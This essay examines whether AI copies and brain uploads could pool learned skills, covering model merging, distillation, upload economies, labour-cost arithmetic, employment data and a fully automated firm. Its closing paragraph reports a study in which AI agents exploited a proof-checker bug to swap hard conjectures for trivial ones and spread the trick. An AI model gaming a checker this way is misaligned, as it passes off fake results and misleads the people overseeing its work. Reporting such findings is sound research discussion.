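This might work, because surgery depends partly on brain areas that control the hands and law mostly on areas that handle language, so the two skills may interfere with each other less than, say, law and accounting. But a merge can fail even if the two kinds of training never alter the same connection. For example, a neuron might fire when its total input reaches 10, and receive 8 when Clara is resting. Surgical training strengthens some of its connections and legal training strengthens others, each raising the resting input to 9.5 in its own copy. The neuron therefore stays quiet at rest in both copies. With λ at 1, the merged Clara's resting input is 8 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 11, and the neuron never stops firing. With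 λ at ½, the input returns to 9.5, but the changes from each kind of training are only half as strong. Artificial networks can have the same problem, but in a brain too much excitation can cause a seizure.

A year of life also changes much more than a skill. If neurons in Clara's brain change roles over time, as they did in the mice that ran a familiar maze, a neuron that helps the surgeon judge depth might help the lawyer remember names, even though it had the same role in both copies at the start. The copies would slowly become more like networks that never had a common starting point. An AI copy's weights change only when someone trains them, so brains may be harder to merge in this respect.

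Software would allow some remedies. A hundred copies could learn surgery while otherwise living different lives, and engineers could average the changes in their connections. Any change they all shared would survive, while random, unrelated changes would shrink to about a tenth of their size. Averaging would isolate the skill if the copies stored it in the same connections, but blur it if they stored it in different ones. Engineers could also try thousands of merges and keep the best. Sotala and Valpola expect uploads who don't mind being modified and deleted to overcome many technical obstacles in this way. But if Chalmers is right about consciousness, every failed merge would be a conscious and possibly very distressed person.

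Distillation might avoid the arithmetic. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe new software for simulating brains that can work out how each setting affects the model's errors. That is the information one needs to train an AI model. In principle, engineers could use it to adjust the lawyer's connections until she responded to surgical cases as the surgeon does, without matching any neurons. Nobody has tried this on anything like a human brain, and it would be expensive. By the estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the same report, a human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second, so one year of Clara's life takes

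10¹⁹ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about a third of the computation that Greenblatt expected the largest AI training runs to use soon, and training might require a great many such years.

The easiest solution may be for one copy to learn both jobs in turn, so that no merging is needed. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy of uploads, Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed. One Clara at double speed would then cost about as much as two at normal speed, and by December she would have spent a year on surgery and a year on law. She might have become a bit rusty at surgery by then.

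The number of trades an upload could learn depends on how long its mind can keep learning. Hanson expects uploads to become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience. At three years per trade, Clara could learn a hundred trades in three hundred years, which would take under four months at a thousand times human speed. That would make her more versatile than anyone alive, though still well short of Patel's model that knows every job. She couldn't learn everything at that speed, however, because people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, as Hanson pointed out in 1994. Those colleagues would at first be ordinary humans, and Clara would spend most of her surgical training waiting for them and her patients to speak and act.

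### Uploads of different people

Suppose the surgeon and the lawyer are uploads of two different people who learned their trades after uploading. Subtracting the surgeon's earlier brain from her present one still gives a list of changes, but they are changes to her own neurons, which have no clear counterparts in the lawyer's brain. Adding them to the lawyer's brain would be like averaging the two small networks with swapped units.

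Neurons are hard to match between people because of how human brains develop, and this needn't be true of every animal. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that fruit flies all have very similar wiring, which drives much of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. One could probably match the neurons of two uploaded flies fairly well, but the skills most worth pooling are the ones people learn.

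Sotala and Valpola are more optimistic about uploads. They argue that once Albert and Bob are running on one computer, connecting a neuron of Albert's to one of Bob's may be no different in kind from connecting two of Albert's own. Joining the two brains would then be a computer science problem, without surgery or electrodes. Sotala and Valpola are right about the engineering, but someone still has to decide which neurons to connect, and two brains of 86 billion neurons each have about 7 × 10²¹ possible pairs. The brains would also have to learn what the new signals mean, though that might not take long, since two years of adjustment would take less than 18 hours at a thousand times human speed.

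A permanent link of this kind between an uploaded surgeon and an uploaded lawyer might give an employer a worker with both skills, without merging the two brains' connections. It would need the hardware for two brains, and combining a thousand trades would need a thousand brains, with 499,500 possible links between pairs of them. By contrast, merging the weights of AI copies produces a model no bigger than one of them.

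Sotala and Valpola also suggest passing on a skill by copying only part of an upload's brain. This is at least well defined between Clara's two copies. If the lawyer received the surgeon's hand-control areas, every connection that crossed the boundary would have an obvious neuron to attach to. But she would lose whatever she had stored in those areas during the year, and she still wouldn't have the surgeon's judgement about when to operate. With a stranger's brain, it isn't clear where the connections should attach.

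Uploading would remove most of the biological obstacles, and copies of one person might then pool skills in some of the ways that AI copies do. Different people would still lack a common starting point. Distillation might get around this, as it does for AI models of different designs.

### Economies of uploads who stay separate

The best-known forecasts about uploads hardly rely on merging. In Hanson's 1994 example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer may agree to be copied if wages are high enough for a copy to pay for its own computer and find life worth living. Copies of a few such uploads could soon fill the profession. Where no upload knows a trade, a copy borrows money to learn it, and many copies of the trained upload then sell their labour to repay the loan. Each skill needs only one long period of training, but the copies start to diverge as soon as they exist. Hanson mentions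 "merging distinct copies" only as something that might become possible when people understand the brain much better, and he says the upload era would then be over.

*The Age of Em* keeps this assumption. Hanson's uploads can be adjusted in a limited set of ways, but nobody can usefully reorganise them because their brains are too complex and poorly understood. This reason is not decisive, since engineers merge AI models without understanding them. Merging works because the models share a starting point and a failed attempt costs little. Copies of one upload would also share a starting point, so the cost and cruelty of failed attempts might matter more than the lack of understanding.

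Without merging, Hanson's economy loses a great deal of learning. Most work is done by what he calls spurs, copies that begin at the start of a working day, typically spend an hour on a task, and end or retire by the day's close. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, partly because nobody has to pay for them to rest, but whatever a spur learns from its task is lost. If a thousand spurs of Clara each discover a better way to word a contract, the original Clara learns none of these improvements unless the spurs leave notes.

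In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) thinks groups of related uploads could go much further in pooling their skills if their members were willing to die for the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism. It could save a copy of a worker at her sharpest, when she is rested and interested in the job, and run a fresh copy from that saved state for every short task. He estimates that this might multiply output severalfold. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. In a seminar the same year, Shulman also applied the idea to copied AI programs.

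These methods select among copies rather than combining them. Suppose ten copies of a nurse each spend a month on a different ward. If the superorganism picks the best one as its template, the next generation knows one ward very well but loses what the other nine copies learned. Teaching methods survive better, because somebody can write them down and use them on other uploads. Shulman also wants to delete copies after a limited time so that their values don't drift, but this deletes their experience too. Merging the copies would preserve more of what they had learned, but also more of the drift in their values.

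Hanson made a similar objection in the 2011 blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that a superorganism that allows only brief copies of one central mind may innovate much less. If copies instead adapt to different tasks, there may be "no easy way to merge their minds", and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best copy for that task. The losses in merged AI models partly support him. But distillation has combined AI specialists with much less loss, so his pessimism may be too strong even for uploads, if anyone can train them the same way.

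Hanson doubts that any of this requires uploads to share their values. Copies can make contracts, own property and trade, as people do. Workers copied from one intensely trained upload would find it fairly easy to cooperate anyway. On either view, the advantage of uploads over living people comes mostly from copying.

### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like a brain because the same processes happen inside it, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would either remember the event or know that it didn't.

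By this standard, nobody has uploaded a person or even a mouse. The largest piece of human brain mapped in full detail is still the cubic millimetre from the patient with epilepsy. Mapping is most advanced in fruit flies. In September 2026, Google and the research institute HHMI Janelia presented a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, the map covers over 166,000 neurons, and people had connected it to video games within days.

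Mineault examined these demonstrations and says that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. The map of the fly's neurons gives the number of connections between them but not their exact strengths or delays. One widely used model therefore gives every neuron the same electrical properties and multiplies all the connection counts by one number, which the researchers found by trial and error.

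Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes joining that model to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. A few of the model's neurons steer the fly, while separate programs trained on real flies' movements control its legs. Eon Systems lists learning among the features largely missing.

The most important gap for pooling is that the virtual fly doesn't learn. It is easy to copy, but the copies have nothing to pool. The problem goes beyond flies. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, identifies the rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days as the critical unknown. The methods that show single connections clearly enough also destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same connections change over a week. Without these rules, a human upload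 might behave plausibly for some seconds or minutes, which is too short to learn a profession.

In the Allen Institute memo *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), scientists estimate that full emulations of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish could take three to eight years, and a human one probably a few decades. The memo predicts that AI will reach human level well before then. It also estimates that the first human upload would take at least about a year even with help from a superintelligent AI, because people or robots would still have to slice a brain and put it under thousands of microscopes. Hanson assumed the opposite order in *The Age of Em*, where he expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when the first uploads went to work. If the memo is right, AI copies will already do most jobs by the time those uploads look for work.

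## What pooled skills mean for the replacement of human labour

Whether AI copies end up doing most jobs depends on their cost as well as their abilities. A model would have to learn nursing only once, but each copy would still need chips to run on and, for much of the work, a robot body.

### Why a model's skill can be in many places at once

Economists call something rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it. A sandwich is rival, but a recipe is nonrival because a million cooks can follow it at once. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) builds a theory of economic growth on this distinction. He gives the design for a new product as an example of something nonrival, and the ability to add as an example of something rival. A person who can add can be in only one place at a time, and the skill disappears when the person dies. It is also expensive to reproduce,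 since "training the second person to add is as costly as training the first".

A trained model makes the ability to add much more like a design, because anyone who has the weights can copy them for the price of some storage. The chips remain rival, because a chip busy with one copy's work can't do something else at the same time.

Romer used the example of a disk-drive company to show why nonrival inputs matter so much for growth. The company spends 10,000 hours engineering a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with 100 more workers doubles the output, and nobody has to design the drive again. If the company had also doubled the engineering hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, it would produce three times as much storage with only twice the inputs.

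Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, applies similar reasoning to models that a company trains once and deploys many times. Companies often train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. A company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies and can also train a better model for them to run. Epoch AI writes the result as

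output = constant × I × Tᵃ

where I is the computation spent on running copies, T is the computation spent on training, and a measures how well extra training substitutes for extra running. Its estimate for a is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, doubling both I and T multiplies output by 2 × 2 = 4. Human economies get some increasing returns too, because a bigger economy can support more research, but they can't copy the researchers.

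The formula holds only within limits, because computing power for training and for running a model can substitute for each other over a few orders of magnitude at most. No amount of training would let a chip produce an original word with less than about one operation. Epoch AI's basic calculation also leaves out prices. If copies filled in four times as many tax returns, each return would probably sell for less.

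Nonrival skill isn't necessarily cheap for the people who use it. Romer pointed out that a company that charges only the cost of making one more unit will never recover what it spent on the design, so it needs some power to charge more. The owner of a model can keep its weights secret and charge an employer almost as much as a human worker would cost. In that case the copies would replace people without making the work much cheaper.

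### The cost of one more worker

If it costs F to train a model, N copies of it are at work, and each costs c to run, then the average cost per AI worker is

F/N + c

The corresponding cost for a person is H + w, where H is the cost of training them and w is their pay. H cannot be divided among workers, because each of them needs the training.

Customer support gives a realistic figure for H. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, cite industry estimates that 60% of support agents leave each year, costing their employers $10,000 to $20,000 per agent. At $15,000, turnover adds 0.6 × $15,000 = $9,000 a year to the cost of each job. The other numbers in this illustration are invented: the agent earns $25,000 a year, a company spends $100 million a year on training a model and keeping it up to date, and running enough of the model to do one agent's work costs $20,000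 a year.

| Number of workers | Yearly cost per AI worker | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $120,000 | $34,000 |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |
| 100,000 | $21,000 | $34,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $20,100 | $34,000 |

The AI becomes cheaper than people at about 7,100 workers. Beyond 100,000, nearly all of the cost per copy is the running cost, c, and adding more copies lowers it by almost nothing. If running a copy cost $40,000 instead, the AI would remain more expensive than people however many copies there were. Spreading the training cost over more copies can therefore make the AI cheaper only if running a copy costs less than employing a person.

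All of this requires only copying. A company with one frozen model can spread the cost of training it over a million copies. Once the copies begin to learn at work, pooling what they learn could lower costs further. It might also lower the cost of training for a second occupation, if the model could reuse what it learned in the first.

The formula also explains why small local tasks are hard to automate. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem and said it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel agreed that one could, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks that are equally specific. If training a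 model for one such task cost $50,000 and only one laboratory could use it, N would be 1, and that laboratory would have to pay the full amount. A new assistant would learn the same task from a few corrections. Patel thinks AI needs continual learning so that a copy can learn local tasks as easily as the assistant does.

### The growing time it takes to reach the frontier

Training people may also be getting harder. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2008) notes that everyone is born knowing almost nothing, so as a field accumulates knowledge, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He calls this the burden of knowledge. People can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but specialising makes them more dependent on colleagues.

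Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. Among people who obtained their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and people who invented alone became less likely to move to a different field for their next patent. In one of Jones's examples, the microprocessor, Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

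Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge specialised more and worked in larger teams, but first-time inventors in those fields were no older. Jones explains this by supposing that people choose between careers, so a field that demanded many more years of study for the same income would attract nobody. The evidence on age is weaker than the rest, because Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and those were not a random sample.

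If 100,000 new inventors each need 0.66 years more preparation than inventors did a decade earlier, together they spend 66,000 more years preparing. An AI model needs to do the extra learning only once, because its copies can share the result. The model might also avoid specialising so narrowly, if it could learn what Hoff, Mazor and Faggin each knew without forgetting any of it. Research is therefore one of the occupations where pooled skill could be worth most, though an inventor also needs ideas that no training data contains.

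### What a thousand copies learn that one does not

Factories usually make things more cheaply as they gain experience, and economists describe this with a learning curve. As an illustration, suppose that a copy's cost for handling an insurance claim follows

cost per claim = A × experience⁻⁰·³

Each doubling of experience then cuts the cost by about 19%. Suppose a thousand copies have each handled a thousand claims. If they pool what they learn, each has the experience of a million claims instead of a thousand, which lowers the cost by a factor of 1,000⁰·³, or about eight. If a claim costs $100 for a copy that has learned alone, the costs with pooling are as follows.

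| Copies that pool their experience | Cost per claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 |
| 10 | $50.12 |
| 100 | $25.12 |
| 1,000 | $12.59 |
| 10,000 | $6.31 |
| 100,000 | $3.16 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.58 |

Every tenfold increase in copies halves the cost, so each equal percentage saving requires more additional copies than the last. The first thousand copies cut the cost by $87, and the next thousand by another $2.36. Patel has these diminishing returns in mind when he doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see anything important that the others had missed. He suspects that the gains will follow a power law in the number of copies, as this curve does.

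On this curve, the millionth copy lowers the cost of a claim by about a twenty-thousandth of a cent, but a million copies can use what it learned. If each handles one more claim, together they save about 48 cents, or 30% of what the millionth copy spends on its own claim. The thousandth copy also saves its much smaller group 30% of the cost of a claim. Each new copy lowers the cost by less, but more copies benefit, and on a curve of this shape the two effects cancel out. Patel's remark is right about how much one copy learns but may underrate what the learning is worth.

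In real work, costs probably stop falling at some point, although the learning curve has no such floor. Once the copies process claims without a wasted step, more experience can't make the work cheaper, and the value of another copy's lessons falls towards zero. Some lessons also take years to learn, however many copies there are. For example, a thousand consultants who each work for one year can't find out how their advice turned out after ten years.

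Pooling among a thousand copies would cut costs by a factor of 7.9 if no experience were lost, and still by a factor of 6.5 if half of it were. This assumes that pooling only loses lessons. A bad merge can also destroy skills the model already had, as happened with the mathematics and coding specialists, and then the copies would have done better to learn alone.

Patel's larger argument depends on copies working in different occupations, where the curve is more favourable. If the company spreads its thousand copies over ten occupations, a hundred in each, pooling within each occupation cuts costs fourfold in all ten instead of eightfold in one, even if the ten groups never merge.

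### From having every skill to doing every job

Suppose that pooling works perfectly and one model has the skills of every occupation. It doesn't follow that it replaces every worker.

AI copies need chips to run, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in May 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. While chips are scarce, their owners will use them for the most profitable work, so they may have a model write software even if it could also do a cleaner's paperwork. The shortage is more likely to delay the replacement of human labour than to prevent it, because the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

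Physical work also needs machines. The 96 robots that packed phones shared one policy, but each needed its own arms, and a robot in one warehouse can't lift a box in another. A plumbing skill that any number of copies can share is worth little until somebody builds a robot that fits under a sink. In the cost formula, c then includes buying and repairing the robot, which doesn't get cheaper just because the skill is free to copy.

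Someone also has to answer for the work. In many countries an audit or a prescription needs the signature of a licensed person, who may lose the licence if the work was careless. A company could accept liability for its model, but a hundred thousand copies with the same weights may all misread the same tax rule in the same week, whereas human accountants make different mistakes at different times. Employers might therefore keep some people to check and sign the work. That would probably save only a small share of the jobs, since one person could sign for many copies.

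Local knowledge is a serious obstacle to replacing workers with AI now, but it might later become an advantage for AI. A copy couldn't learn from copies at other companies which of its own company's customers always pays late. But Patel thinks that AI able to learn like a person would be easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It could read all of the company's messages and files within minutes and acquire what the company's other copies had learned. The company would also avoid the risk of a bad hire, because it would be adding another copy of a worker it had already tested.

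Then there are the tasks that remain when AI does most of a job. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as weak links, meaning that the scarcest task limits the output of all the others. In a simple version of their formula with ten tasks,

output = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀)

where each Y is the amount of one task that gets done. If every Y is 10, output is 1. If machines then do an unlimited amount of one task for nothing, output rises only to 1.11. With five such tasks it reaches 2, and with nine it reaches 10. Only when machines take over the tenth task does the limit disappear. Output rises faster if the people whose tasks disappear move to the tasks that are left, but most of the gain still comes near the end.

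Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller model to American data and used it to project growth. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that large gains come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

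These dates are rough because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". Past automation also mostly came one task at a time, with one machine for threshing grain and another for welding cars. A single model with the skills of every office job could remove many weak links at once, though the physical ones would remain. The slower forecast may therefore be a poor guide to the case Patel describes.

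### Comparative advantage and the price of computation

The best lawyer in a town may also be its fastest typist, but she still hires a secretary because her hours are limited and typing would take time from her legal work. Economists call this comparative advantage, and people often cite it as a reason that humans will keep some work even if AI is better at all of it. The owner of an AI lawyer can run another copy to do the typing, so this reasoning holds only as long as the chips for another copy are scarce.

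*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what happens when skills stop being scarce. The paper assumes that computers can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks. If people kept all the delivery work for themselves while machines made more and more goods, deliveries would soon hold back the rest of the economy, and it would become profitable to use machines there as well. By this reasoning, machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them.

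The value of a worker in such an economy is the value of the computation she saves:

highest possible wage = price of computation × computation needed to do her work

If a computer can do an hour of bookkeeping with $5 worth of computation, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $5 for that hour. Wages stay above zero because the computation has other uses, and in Restrepo's model wages are higher on average than before. But they stop rising with the economy. Computation produces nearly all of the growth and its owners receive nearly all of the income, so labour's share approaches zero.

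That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁷ each come to 8 × 10²⁶, so computing capacity would have to grow about 800,000-fold to match them. But a model may need far less computation than a brain for the same job, and people would then lose their share much sooner.

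Some supplementary work might stay with people because nobody thinks automating it is worth the computation. Fortune (2026) emphasised this part of the paper, which suggests that much of what people do today may fall into this category. Restrepo's possible examples include crafts, hospitality and customer support. Such lists are uncertain, since customer support is among the fields where companies have adopted AI fastest. Work that people keep for this reason would pay less than the cost of automating it.

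Restrepo's assumption that enough computation can replace a person in any job seems too strong for some kinds of social work, because computation can't provide what customers want when they are paying for a person to do the work. Many people might not insist on a human therapist in the paper's example, where a tireless AI with the skills of the best therapists is available. But audiences still prefer to watch people play chess, even though computers have beaten the best players for decades.

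Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached a more conditional result in 2024. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in the equipment people work with. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human ability has an upper limit and machines reach it. They may fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than new investment can employ them. Pooling would matter because a model that learned every occupation within a few years would leave little time for investment to catch up.

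### AI that taught novices what the best workers do

Pooled skill can also help workers, as Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found at a large American software company. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an AI assistant that suggested replies and found relevant technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, labelled by how well they went and whether the agent was a top performer. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

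Teammates received the assistant at different times, because its makers could hold only a limited number of small training sessions each week and managers tried to send members of the same team to different ones. Using data on 5,172 people, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents who already had the assistant with those who did not. It raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents improved by about 30%. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

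The pooled skills in this case came from people. A model collected what the best agents did and made it available to the others, who began to write more like them. Many of those habits, such as asking one more question before settling on a diagnosis, are hard to put into a manual. The agents also seem to have learned from the suggestions. When the assistant broke down, they still solved more problems than they had before using it, and the effect was larger for those who had used it longer. So AI can partly make up for people's inability to copy skills from one another, although each agent still had to learn by doing the work.

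The top agents followed the model's suggestions more and more, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. If they stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the model may have less to learn from, and the agents weren't paid extra for what it learned from their conversations. The study couldn't show what happened to hiring or wages. A company whose novices improve so quickly might employ more of them, or it might use the same recordings to train a model to replace them.

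Alibaba ran a randomised experiment with a similar assistant for agents who handle returns and refunds. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that agents with the assistant worked faster and customers rated them more highly. But customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days, so the agents were not solving more problems. The weakest agents again gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. These agents were handling several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each conversation, which may have broken their concentration. The experiment is good evidence about AI assistance but weaker evidence about pooling, because it did not test whether the weaker agents were picking up the habits of the stronger ones.

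### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. They grouped occupations by how much of the work language models could help with or do, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

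Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no general loss of jobs to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

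Employers created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, since young workers were also leaving exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI explains all of this. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and allowing for education cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were losing ground before ChatGPT existed, although the gap kept widening long after the boom had reversed. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 in a national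 survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) adds that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. It presents the results as early signs and does not claim that AI caused them.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites two other studies with conflicting results. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI, while Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer young people just after ChatGPT's release. Some of this decline may have begun earlier.

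None of these employment figures tests whether copies can pool what they learn on the job. They concern AI in general, and most models in use in those years kept the same weights from one conversation to the next. At most, they show what happens when employers can buy a nonrival version of skills already in books and other text. That would fit another pattern in the payroll data, in which young people lost ground in occupations that rely on formal, written knowledge, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

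If practical knowledge protects experienced workers, AI copies that keep learning on the job would threaten them more than today's models do, because the copies would acquire the same kind of knowledge and share it with each other. The customer-support assistant had already learned some of this knowledge from recorded chats. Employers who hire fewer beginners may also end up with fewer experienced workers, which would give them more reason to rely on the copies.

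## What pooled learning adds to a group of AI copies

An employer who replaces people with AI copies will usually be replacing a team, because people seldom do complicated work alone. A model with the skills of every job would know far more trades than any one person, but a hospital's staff already combine many trades. In the last step of the argument, Patel goes beyond range of skills and claims that an AI collective, meaning many copies or models working together on shared goals, can outdo human organisations.

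### The right comparison

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person at most mental work, and "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them and take perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with later technology could match any superintelligence by building one and using it to solve the problem.

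Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence in this sense, one of which is a collective of AIs that don't each have to be more capable than a person. They think human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from having members who specialise. AI groups clearly have the first advantage, but their specialists are often the same model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical copies can gain beyond parallel work. Copies that had each learned a different job would be more specialised than copies that differ only in their instructions.

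Comparing one person with one copy can therefore mislead in both directions. A company that can run ten thousand copies that cooperate well could have a much better engineering department, even if each copy is slightly worse than a good engineer. But a copy that is better than any engineer might add little to a department whose other members make the same mistakes.

### Patel's automated firm

Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a company in which AIs do all the work, including management. He is only 25% sure that this picture is roughly right. His example is Google, run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of this AI replace 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the software and answer every customer. A central model, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialised copies and absorbs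 what they learn. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computation for the central model, because a single good decision might be worth billions.

Only some of the firm's advantages depend on merging.

| What the firm can do | Source of the gain |
|---|---|
| Employ a million engineers as good as its best one | Copying |
| Put the same successful team on a thousand projects | Copying |
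| Found a new company with the same culture | Copying |
| Pass on a colleague's view of a problem with little misunderstanding | Communication |
| Rely on staff who all want the firm to succeed | Shared aims |
| Give one central model the experience of every worker | Merging |

Copying alone could be very valuable. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep computer chips improving at their traditional pace as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A company with AI researchers could run twenty times as many within hours if it had enough chips and diverted those chips from other work.

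Copying also lets a firm evolve. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who can't be copied. An AI firm could duplicate its best department, vary the copies a little and keep whichever earned most. Good methods would then spread even if no two workers merged. Patel expects such firms to grow very large, because easy coordination removes a reason to buy services from outside. He doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy, since its internal plans could become unrealistic without the test of profit and loss.

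An AI chief executive would need more than copies of itself. If Pichai gave each of 200,000 employees one minute, the conversations would take 3,333 hours, or about 83 working weeks. Copies of an AI executive could hold them all in the same minute, and Genewein and colleagues expect AI organisations to need fewer layers of management. But each copy would know only what one employee had said. Someone would still have to combine the 200,000 answers, which is much of what middle managers do now. The company could summarise the answers or train the central model on them, and how well the company works would depend on how much information is lost in the process.

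### Whether knowledge would transfer perfectly

Patel writes that tacit knowledge from millions of copies will be "perfectly preserved, shared, and given due consideration", but current methods fall far short of this. Merged specialists often do worse than each specialist did in its own field, and the best distillation result recovered 97% of a small improvement. Patel also expects models to communicate through their internal activations, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". That is plausible for fresh copies, but copies whose weights have changed through different work may misread one another's activations.

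Better methods may fix much of this, but giving everything due consideration would still cost computation. Running a standard language model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training it on a token takes about six. If the central model is the same size as its copies and learns from everything they write, then

share of operations spent on learning = 6 ÷ (2 + 6) = 75%

Chips do training work more efficiently than they write text, so the share of the cost would be lower. Even so, a firm would be foolish to spend so much on learning from routine emails. It would pick out the experience that seemed useful, and some of what it left out would turn out to matter. Human companies have the same trouble with reports to the boss, but an AI firm could keep complete records and go back to them later.

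### Whether copies would have conflicts of interest

Employees don't always want what their employer wants, so they may protect their own department or hide a mistake. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Patel says the AI copies working in his firm would not have this problem among themselves. Copies have no mortgages or careers, so he is probably right that many of the usual conflicts of interest would disappear.

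But having the same weights doesn't guarantee having the same goals. A copy's goals also depend on its instructions and on what it has learned since the copies separated. Patel suggests that the firm might give more money and computation to departments that perform better. Such a system favours copies that make their department look good, whether or not it is doing well. Copies that kept learning under that pressure could develop the rivalries he hopes to avoid.

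Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. When the agents ran into difficulty, one found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Word spread quickly, and other agents used the trick. Some agents told their peers that this was cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues thought these objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters.

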